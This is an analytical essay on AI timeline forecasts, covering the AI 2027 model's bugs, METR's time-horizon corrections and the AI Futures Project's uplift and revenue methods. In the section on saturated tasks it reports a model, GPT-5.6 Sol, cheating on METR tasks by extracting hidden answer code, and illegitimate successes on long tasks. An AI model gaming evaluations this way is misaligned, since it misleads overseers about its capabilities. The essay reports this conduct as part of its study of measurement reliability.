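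At that point the code made algorithmic progress 64% too fast. In the original model, algorithms accounted for half of AI progress and AI did not speed up the other half, the growth of computing power, so overall progress was about 40% too fast.

Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. A rough calculation with Lifland's central figures gives a similar delay. The fix lengthens any route to the target by about a quarter, which adds about five months if doublings get faster and ten if they keep the same pace.

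The fix, which moved the forecast date later, also weakened one of titotal's other objections. Titotal had argued against the accelerating curve because the faulty version fitted METR's past data badly. The corrected version fitted much better, though the authors admit that this was largely luck because they had not tested the fit before publishing.

Correcting another bug did not change any of the forecast dates, because the bug was in a curve that no simulation used. The curve, shown on the *AI 2027* website, depicted rising time horizons, with each doubling supposed to be 15% easier than the last. Lifland had drawn it separately as an illustration, using a formula that did not follow that rule. Kokotajlo and Alexander cited the curve when new AI systems appeared to match it, so readers could easily take it for the model's output, and Titotal was right to object to that.

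### Twenty-seven months of corrections

Before titotal's critique appeared in June 2025, Lifland had revised the model in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic's page lists how much each change moved the time-horizon model's median.

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Chance of acceleration starts lower and rises with the horizon | 5 months later |
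| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | 1 month later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| New assumptions about growth in staff and computing power | No change |

Together these moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. (The separate effects add up to 21 months instead of 18, partly because each comes from a limited number of random simulations.) Fixing titotal's bug as well moved the median to November 2029. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

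Measured from April 2025, the expected wait for a superhuman coder rose from 28 months to 55, and the bug accounts for a third of that 27-month increase. The biggest single change was to the treatment of diminishing returns. The code had done what Lifland intended, but the idea behind it was too simple. In the revised version, each doubling of cumulative research yields the same amount of progress, so the work gets harder as discoveries accumulate.

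The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The odds fell from 11:9 to 3:7, a factor of 2.85. Evidence would have the same effect if it were almost three times as likely to appear if no superhuman coder arrives by then as if one does. No probability is given for the bug fix alone. If it caused a third of the fall in log odds, as it did a third of the delay, it would have lowered 55% to about 46%.

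Few readers should have changed their own probability by 25 points, because few should have relied on the model alone. Suppose a reader thought there was a 40% chance that the model was a good guide, and that if it wasn't, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was 10%. Her overall probability would fall from 28% to 18%.

The corrections may also be evidence about mistakes that nobody has found yet. Almost all of the known errors made the forecast date too early. In December 2025 Lifland reported another, in his estimate of how long it would take to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap, and correcting it would again make the date later. The authors may have looked less hard at results that agreed with what they expected, or critics who doubted the early date may have gone looking for errors that would explain it. The bug was a coding slip, so it is weak evidence about the model's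 assumptions. But a simple comparison with the past would have exposed it, so the authors published before doing a basic test.

### Forecasts that already allowed for error

From the start, the authors' personal forecasts were later than their models' dates. In April 2025, Lifland's two models had medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. He had allowed for the possibility that the framework was poor or that important factors were missing, and he expected missing factors to cause delays more often than speedups.

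The corrections brought the time-horizon model to within about a year of the forecast he already held. He still moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing the corrections and new evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. If his allowance for unknown errors had been meant for exactly these mistakes, the corrections would have given him no reason to move. But the move can be reasonable, because such an allowance covers many possible errors, and finding a few large ones doesn't rule out the others. Someone who finds more errors than she expected should make her allowance larger.

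When titotal's critique first came out, Lifland and Kokotajlo said in a forum comment that it was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the comment to say that a significant move was plausible. They had judged the size of the effect before rerunning the model with the bug fixed, and a rerun was the only part of the dispute that did not depend on anyone's judgement.

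The second model gave only limited protection against such errors. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to overcome further obstacles, such as handling large bodies of code. Lifland trusted it more than the time-horizon model, but both applied the same speed-up from AI research, so they were not independent checks. According to titotal, removing that speed-up from the original version of the second model, with Lifland's inputs, moved the median four years later.

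The forecasters' disagreements were also larger than the effect of the bug. The second model gave a median of 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with those of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. The FutureSearch forecasters' overall median was 2033, while Lifland and Jurkovic's was 2028, so a reader who did not know whom to trust already faced a five-year spread before anyone found a mistake in the code. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* how the two groups' views of the remaining obstacles differed.

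### Making decisions with a flawed model

Beyond the bugs, titotal argued that the model had neither a strong theoretical basis nor a record of matching data, and a physicist expects one or the other before anyone acts on a model. Titotal did not mind rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objected to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". Titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and offered no rival forecast because precise dates would, in titotal's view, only encourage overconfidence.

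Lifland and his co-authors reply that people have to make such decisions anyway. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. If she ignores AGI, she is in effect assuming that it is far away, and if she avoids every expensive long-term commitment because the future is uncertain, she is in effect assuming that it may be close. Lifland thinks she would decide better with an explicit probability, and that combining a model with intuition gives a better estimate than intuition alone.

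Zvi mostly sided with the AI 2027 authors. He thought titotal was holding a forecast about human institutions to the standards of physics, and that the criticisms affected only the dates and probabilities, not the basic picture of AI speeding up its own development. He agreed with a forum commenter called Thane that a model can be too poor to use even if nobody has a better one, but he thought this one was good enough.

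The probability can still determine what someone should do. If a student would skip law school only when the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 is above 40%, lowering the estimate from 55% to 30% reverses her decision. A government deciding whether to prepare for such systems might act at 5%, so the correction would change little for it. The authors are therefore right that 30% is a serious possibility, and that plans meant to hold up under extreme uncertainty should cover both early and late dates.

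Their argument is weaker when they use the 30% as evidence that their main claim survived the critique. That number comes from the corrected version of the same model, and the shape of its curve still rests mainly on judgement. Someone who rejects the accelerating curve altogether would get a lower figure, though Lifland said in June 2025 that it would still be above 10% if they accepted his other assumptions. The forecasters also had a reason from outside the model, which was that many researchers at AI companies considered AGI by 2027 plausible. Bugs in the code don't affect that reason, although those researchers could share the forecasters' biases.

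### Did the model produce the belief?

Some readers thought the bugs should hardly matter, because the model had never been the real basis of the forecast. One forum commenter suspected that the authors had adjusted the model's many inputs until the results matched their intuitions. He had given some weight to the intuitions of forecasters with a good record but very little to the calculations, so correcting the calculations gave him little reason to change his mind. Another commenter defended the authors. He saw the model as a check that their picture of the future did not conflict with existing trends, and thought nobody should have expected it to generate that picture.

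The project's history partly supports this. The scenario's date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began in early 2024, more than a year before METR published its time-horizon trend. He thought then that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. Lifland told Filan that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story to a later year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes to its dates.

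The modelling moved Lifland's AGI forecast earlier and Kokotajlo's later. Lifland's median was in the mid-2030s a year before publication and 2031 by April 2025, partly because the models gave early dates. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he concluded from the second model that the remaining obstacles would take longer. Both used the model to form their views as well as to check them, so a bug that made its dates too early was a reason to revise whatever they had taken from it.

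How much a reader should change her forecast depends on how much she relied on the model. If she took it as a straightforward extrapolation of data and adopted its 55%, she should lower her estimate to 30% or less, and probably further once she learns how many inputs were judgement-based estimates. If she trusted only Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster, the bug is slight evidence about how carefully the team tests its code and almost no evidence about his reasons for expecting AGI soon.

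A reader who treated the model as a check should also ask how likely the check was to fail. Suppose forecasters who can choose their inputs have a 95% chance of getting an early date from the model if early dates are realistic, and an 80% chance if they are not. Passing the check then multiplies the odds that early dates are realistic by only about 1.2, and learning that a bug helped the model pass can cancel at most that increase. Anyone who argues that the bug should barely lower confidence in 2027 because the model was only a check must therefore accept that the model gave little reason to raise it. The corrected version still gives a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so it passes the weaker test of whether that date was possible.

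## METR's time horizons and what one mistake says about others

The AI 2027 model took its starting point, a time horizon of 15 minutes, from METR's measurements. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. A METR researcher then checked the rest of the analysis for other problems and published the results, including the unflattering ones.

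### From task times to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). By early 2026 its test suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one-second jobs to projects of more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as each task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. An AI then attempts every task, usually six or eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.

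For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of a task, and h is the AI's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures correspond to a slope of about 0.6.

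METR also publishes a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. It redraws the tasks and attempts at random many times, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.6 the range is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy this measurement is.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

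METR meant to choose the h and β that made the recorded passes and fails most probable. Until March 3, 2026, its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, so it favoured flatter curves than the data supported. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise. METR concedes in a follow-up note that there was no good reason to pull these slopes towards zero.

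Flattening a curve can move its 50% point in either direction. Suppose the data establish that a strong AI succeeds on 70% of three-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its success rate falls to 50% at 12.3 hours. If a penalty lowers the slope to 0.53, the 50% point moves up to 14.8 hours. For a weak AI that succeeds on 30% of ten-minute tasks, the same flattening moves the 50% point down from 2.4 minutes to 2.0. The 80% horizon gets shorter for both, dropping from 73 minutes to 65 for the strong AI.

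The penalty made progress in 50% horizons look slightly too fast, because it tended to lower the results of weak, older models and raise those of strong, newer ones. Suppose, for example, that the newest horizon was 25% too high and an old one was correct. If METR had measured eight doublings between them, there were really about 7.7, so the true doubling time was about 4% longer than the measured one.

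Forecasters who use 80% horizons, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, should adjust in the other direction. The penalty generally made those horizons too short, so correcting it moves their forecasts slightly earlier if nothing else changes.

### Converting the error into months

On a steady trend, the wait until AI reaches some target horizon is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

Cutting the starting horizon by 20% adds log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, to the number of doublings still needed. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, this adds a delay of 1.3 to 2.3 months. The published 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, which adds a delay of five weeks at METR's recent doubling time of 129 days.

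As in Bio Anchors, an error in the starting level causes the same delay no matter how far away the target is, but an error in the growth rate matters more for distant targets.

METR's own work includes an example of this difference. In January 2026 it added tasks and changed its testing software. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that this raised the horizon of the best model at the time by only 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That brings a forecast forward by four and a half months over four doublings, and by a year and a half over 16. Although the update didn't correct a mistake, it mattered more for most forecasts than the March correction.

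### The search for further mistakes

The METR researcher who explained the correction wrote that finding one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others". The follow-up tested several other analysis methods that seemed just as reasonable. The table shows how each one changes the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure. The last column converts each fall into time at 129 days per doubling.

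| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (corrected figure) | 12 hours | None |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Use a different curve | As low as 8 hours | 2.5 months |
| Adjust for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours | 3 months |
| Use private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3 months |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for noise | 5.3 hours | 5 months |

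The shape of the curve matters because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Such failures are very unlikely under a steep curve, so the fitting method flattens the whole curve to make them more probable. To show this, the researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve was now steeper.

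About 15% of the tasks are public, and the check on private tasks addressed the worry that models had seen the public ones in training. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. The researcher suspected that the result mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

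The researcher was least sure about the task lengths. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated lengths most for the tasks recorded as longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate by how much, the researcher added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no noise. This lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the researcher could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

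Each of these changes alone leaves Opus 4.6's horizon inside its published interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When the researcher combined private tasks with the noise adjustment, four different curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, two of them slightly below the interval.

Staying inside the interval is only a partial defence, because METR's random redrawing accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the AI's attempts, but not for a badly chosen curve or wrong task lengths. If those problems make horizons too high, the whole interval should move down. The same problems affect all the best models similarly, so averaging over several models would not remove them.

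An outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), found an error in the other direction. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, although these attempts suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* included them, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If horizons were also cut by 30% to correct for noisy task lengths, the net change would be between a 10% fall and a 3% rise. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

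What the trend means is less certain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that doubling a task's length always adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. According to Metavert, the best models' time horizons rose from about 4 minutes to between 15 and 30 during 2024, so some of that year's rapid growth may be due more to the tasks than to better models.

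### When the tasks run out

To estimate an AI's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually passes and some that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its task suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

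The scarcity of tasks was a problem even for weaker models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. But its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

Cheating created a larger problem in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest and lowest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 19 months of progress at the 129-day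 rate. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Metavert also reports that, in a review published in May 2026, METR found at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The March check could not have caught this, because it examined how METR analysed the recorded successes, not whether they were genuine.

METR released a new version of its measurements in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks raise the limit on what METR can measure, but their lengths are harder to establish. In an earlier METR note, one of the original paper's main authors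 acknowledged that for most of the longer tasks then in use, METR had only estimates of how long they take humans.

### The chance of a flaw nobody has found

*Probing the Improbable* makes the general case for allowing for unknown mistakes. Ord and colleagues use a formula that includes the probability that an argument is flawed, which they estimate from retractions of scientific papers. Journals had retracted about six papers in every 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher.

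Simple calculations also often go wrong. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think people who assess risks are probably more reliable, and suggest a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation. At that rate, an analysis with 300 calculations has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake. So a large forecasting model was already fairly likely to contain a mistake before anyone found one.

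One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York State. It put the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation, partly because similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

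The argument that the collider was safe did contain a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. They corrected the argument and still concluded that the collider was safe, with a risk below one in a trillion per year.

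Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments. A later report did this, giving three arguments to address the fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create black holes. The first was that such black holes would decay at once. The second was that any that didn't decay couldn't lose their electric charge, so natural ones should already have done visible damage. The third was that, even if the first two arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that any black hole would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth.

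If an argument puts a risk at two in a billion, almost any flaw in it means that the true figure is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that this doesn't hold for less extreme estimates, which a flaw could make too high or too low. An unknown mistake in METR's analysis could likewise make a time horizon too long or too short, so allowing for one should mainly widen the range. When Lifland allowed for mistakes in his models, by contrast, he also moved his forecast later.

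### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

When two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten errors, which suggests that she catches about 60% of all errors, so her 12 should be about 60% of the total. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

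The estimate assumes that both reviewers examined the same version of the work, that everything they listed is an error, and that they can tell when they both found the same error. It also assumes that they worked independently and that all errors are equally easy to find.

That last assumption usually fails. Suppose an analysis has ten obvious errors, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. Two reviewers would each find 12 errors on average, with about seven found by both, most of them obvious. The formula would then give an estimate of about 21 errors, when there are 50. The estimate is also too low when reviewers share a background or read each other's notes, because their findings overlap too much. If one checks only the code and the other only the theory, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

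The estimate is unstable because the numbers are small. With five shared errors instead of six, the estimated number of undiscovered errors rises from four to seven, and with seven it falls to two. The formula also doesn't measure how serious the errors are, and one undiscovered error in a growth rate may matter more than a dozen in starting levels.

METR's researcher and ErnestScribbler do not meet the conditions for this estimate. METR's note had already listed failed human attempts among what it had not yet modelled, so ErnestScribbler was partly addressing a known gap. Both were also mostly measuring the effects of debatable choices, which are harder to count than errors.

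### When to lower trust and when to restore it

Finding one error is some evidence that the people who did the work make many, because readers don't already know their error rate. If errors occurred independently at a known rate, finding one would reveal nothing about how many others there were.

Suppose 80% of research teams are careful and make an average of one serious error per analysis, while the other 20% are careless and average eight. A thorough review has a 50% chance of catching each error. Before learning what the review found, a reader should expect it to have missed 1.2 errors on average. The table shows how that number changes depending on what the review found, assuming errors occur at random around each team's average.

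| What the reader hears | Chance that the team is careless | Expected errors still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| The review found at least one error | 38% | 1.8 |
| It found none | 1% | 0.5 |
| It found exactly one | 6% | 0.7 |
| It found exactly two | 33% | 1.6 |
| It found exactly three | 79% | 3.3 |

A reader who hears only that a reviewer found an error should trust the work less. If she also learns that the review was thorough and found no other errors, she should trust the work more than she did before the review, because a careless team would probably have made several.

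The calculation applies only if somebody has completed a review. If a critic finds an error after reading a tenth of some code that nobody else has checked, a similar rate in the rest would mean nine more. An error that a basic test would have caught, like the bug in the AI 2027 model, is also stronger evidence of carelessness than a subtle one. Nobody was likely to notice METR's penalty from the results alone, because it changed recent 50% horizons by at most 20%, while the confidence intervals on those horizons often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

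An error found in work that several people have already reviewed is also evidence about the reviews. The collider analysis was an important part of an official safety assessment, so a reader who learned of its flaw had reason to trust such assessments less, even after Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument.

A completed check should restore trust only in what it covered. METR checked the statistics and found no second clear mistake, which is good evidence that the code is right. It is weaker evidence that the horizons are right, because the check did not examine cheating or failed human attempts. METR was also checking its own work and might have missed problems that an outsider would notice. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis helps with this, but it supports the doubling time much more strongly than any particular model's horizon. The paper author who wrote the earlier METR note considers the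 trend the more important result anyway.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have recorded lengths for those tasks that were too short, because the people who did the easy tasks would have taken longer on them. The best models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

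## Three methods for forecasting automated coding in 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the forecasting model it had published in April. The new AI Futures Model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

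The model projects how effective compute will grow, including growth from AI's help with research. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. At first the team estimated that level only from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate it, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from how much money AI companies earn. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident in it.

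### The trouble with time horizons alone

To turn time horizons into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's central estimate was three years of human working time, while the AI Futures Project's supplementary notes gave Lifland's as 125 years. The estimates are 5.4 doublings apart, or two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling the two forecasters then assumed.

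Automating coding may require an infinite horizon. One reader argued that a finite one would be enough, because an engineer spends at most about ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably finished ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Its horizon could keep growing exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which people and AI both achieve more the longer they work. AI starts ahead but gains less from each extra hour, so people overtake it on long tasks. Once AI gains more per hour than people do, they never overtake it, and its horizon is infinite. He agreed that it was also reasonable to assume exponential growth and a lower requirement, as the reader did. The two views can lead to very different dates, so the team wanted evidence that did not depend on choosing between them.

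### Revenue and coding uplift

The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In the revenue method, the AI Futures Project extends this trend to guess how much revenue the company would have on reaching the Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than ability, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The team expects Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow, with central estimates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. If the Automated Coder corresponded to a hundred times today's revenue, reaching it would take two years at tenfold yearly growth and a little over two and a half at sixfold.

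The team prefers the method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is the part AI adds:

wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and changes one of his inputs at a time.

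| Inputs | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

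Lowering the estimate of current uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays the forecast date by a year. The estimate falls by only 40%, but uplift minus 1 falls by 80%. Errors in the required uplift matter less. Replacing 20 with the 32 implied by the full model adds less than four months.

One reader questioned whether any amount of uplift could define the milestone. If AI multiplies human programmers' output a hundredfold but produces nothing without them, a company that fired them would lose all of that output. On this view, evidence that AI can work without human coders should count for much more than evidence of growing uplift.

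### How much AI speeds up programmers

Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 is a compromise between widely differing estimates. The lowest come from METR's experiments. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers completing 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but they had taken 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84.

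METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten people from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (an uplift of 1.22), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (an uplift of 1.04). Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing developers and tasks, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% even with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Their absence alone may therefore not explain the gap between METR's experiments and Kokotajlo's figure, although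 engineers at AI companies had better tools by August 2026 than METR's participants had in 2025.

Surveys give much higher numbers. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed rises more than value when people use AI to do more of what it is good at, such as building interactive data displays that nobody urgently needs. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains.

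The doubling time also relies on surveys. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's team lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model, and he settled on five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The team defends the surveys by arguing that exaggeration affects the growth rate only if it has been increasing.

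That defence requires staff to exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor in both surveys. The developers in METR's first trial also believed their uplift was 1.25, even though AI was slowing them down. If Anthropic's engineers were equally mistaken in their first survey, uplift minus 1 was negative and had no doubling time to extrapolate. The two surveys also used different samples and averages. The first reported the median for a group chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second reported the geometric mean of a broader poll.

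METR's survey responses imply slower growth. Respondents put the uplift in the value of their work at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled every seven months. They forecast 2.5 for March 2027, which lengthens the doubling time to about 20 months. If that pace continued, the uplift Kokotajlo requires would be seven years away.

### Were the three methods independent?

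Kokotajlo wrote that the methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs and let the model calculate the dates. The methods are independent in one respect, since each uses a different kind of evidence to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. All three share the rest of the calculation, including the projections of computing power and research staff and the equations for how AI speeds up its own development. Halstead noted that the team had not updated some of the projections since December and that he now expected companies to spend more on computing. If computing power grows faster than the model assumes, all three dates are too late.

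The evidence also overlaps. Anthropic's staff surveys inform the uplift estimate, its sales inform the revenue estimate, and Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he requires because of its model Claude Opus 4.6. An exceptional year for Anthropic could make all three methods give dates that are too early.

Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for every method himself. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. Even without seeing results, a forecaster who expects automated coding around 2028 may find inputs that lead to that date the most plausible.

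The value of an extra method depends on how much its errors have in common with those of the others. If n estimates each have a typical error (a standard deviation) of s years, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

If three estimates each have an error of two years and the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error of 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has an error of 1.8 years, barely better than a single estimate. Adding more methods with the same error and correlation could not bring it below 1.7 years. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kokotajlo's methods, but 0.7 would not be surprising given how much they share.

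Correlated estimates also agree more often, which makes their agreement less informative. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, two independent estimates fall within six months of each other about 14% of the time. At a correlation of 0.7, they do so about 25% of the time. Even close agreement cannot reveal an error that affects every estimate equally.

### When agreement protects a conclusion

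Richard Levins (1966) addressed the same problem in biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, he observed that every usable model simplifies nature and is therefore partly false. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if models with different simplifications reach the same result, that result probably does not come from any one simplification.

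Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of them is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a falsehood. Wimsatt, who developed Levins's idea, gave an example from research on natural selection between groups of animals. Many mathematical models predicted that such selection would have little effect, but the biologist Michael Wade found that they shared assumptions that favoured this result.

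In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach proposed judging a new method by which rival explanations it can eliminate. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Observing more pollen could not have ruled this out. Brown ruled it out by observing that particles of lifeless matter jiggled too.

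By this standard the uplift method does add something, because it gives the forecast some support even if METR's tasks are too unlike real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A starting horizon 33 times too long makes a forecast five doublings too early, or 20 months at four months per doubling, unless the forecaster allowed for the gap when setting the requirement. Correcting the horizon would not change the uplift or revenue calculations, so those would still support the original date. However, poor performance on real work might be a reason to doubt that current uplift is as high as 2.

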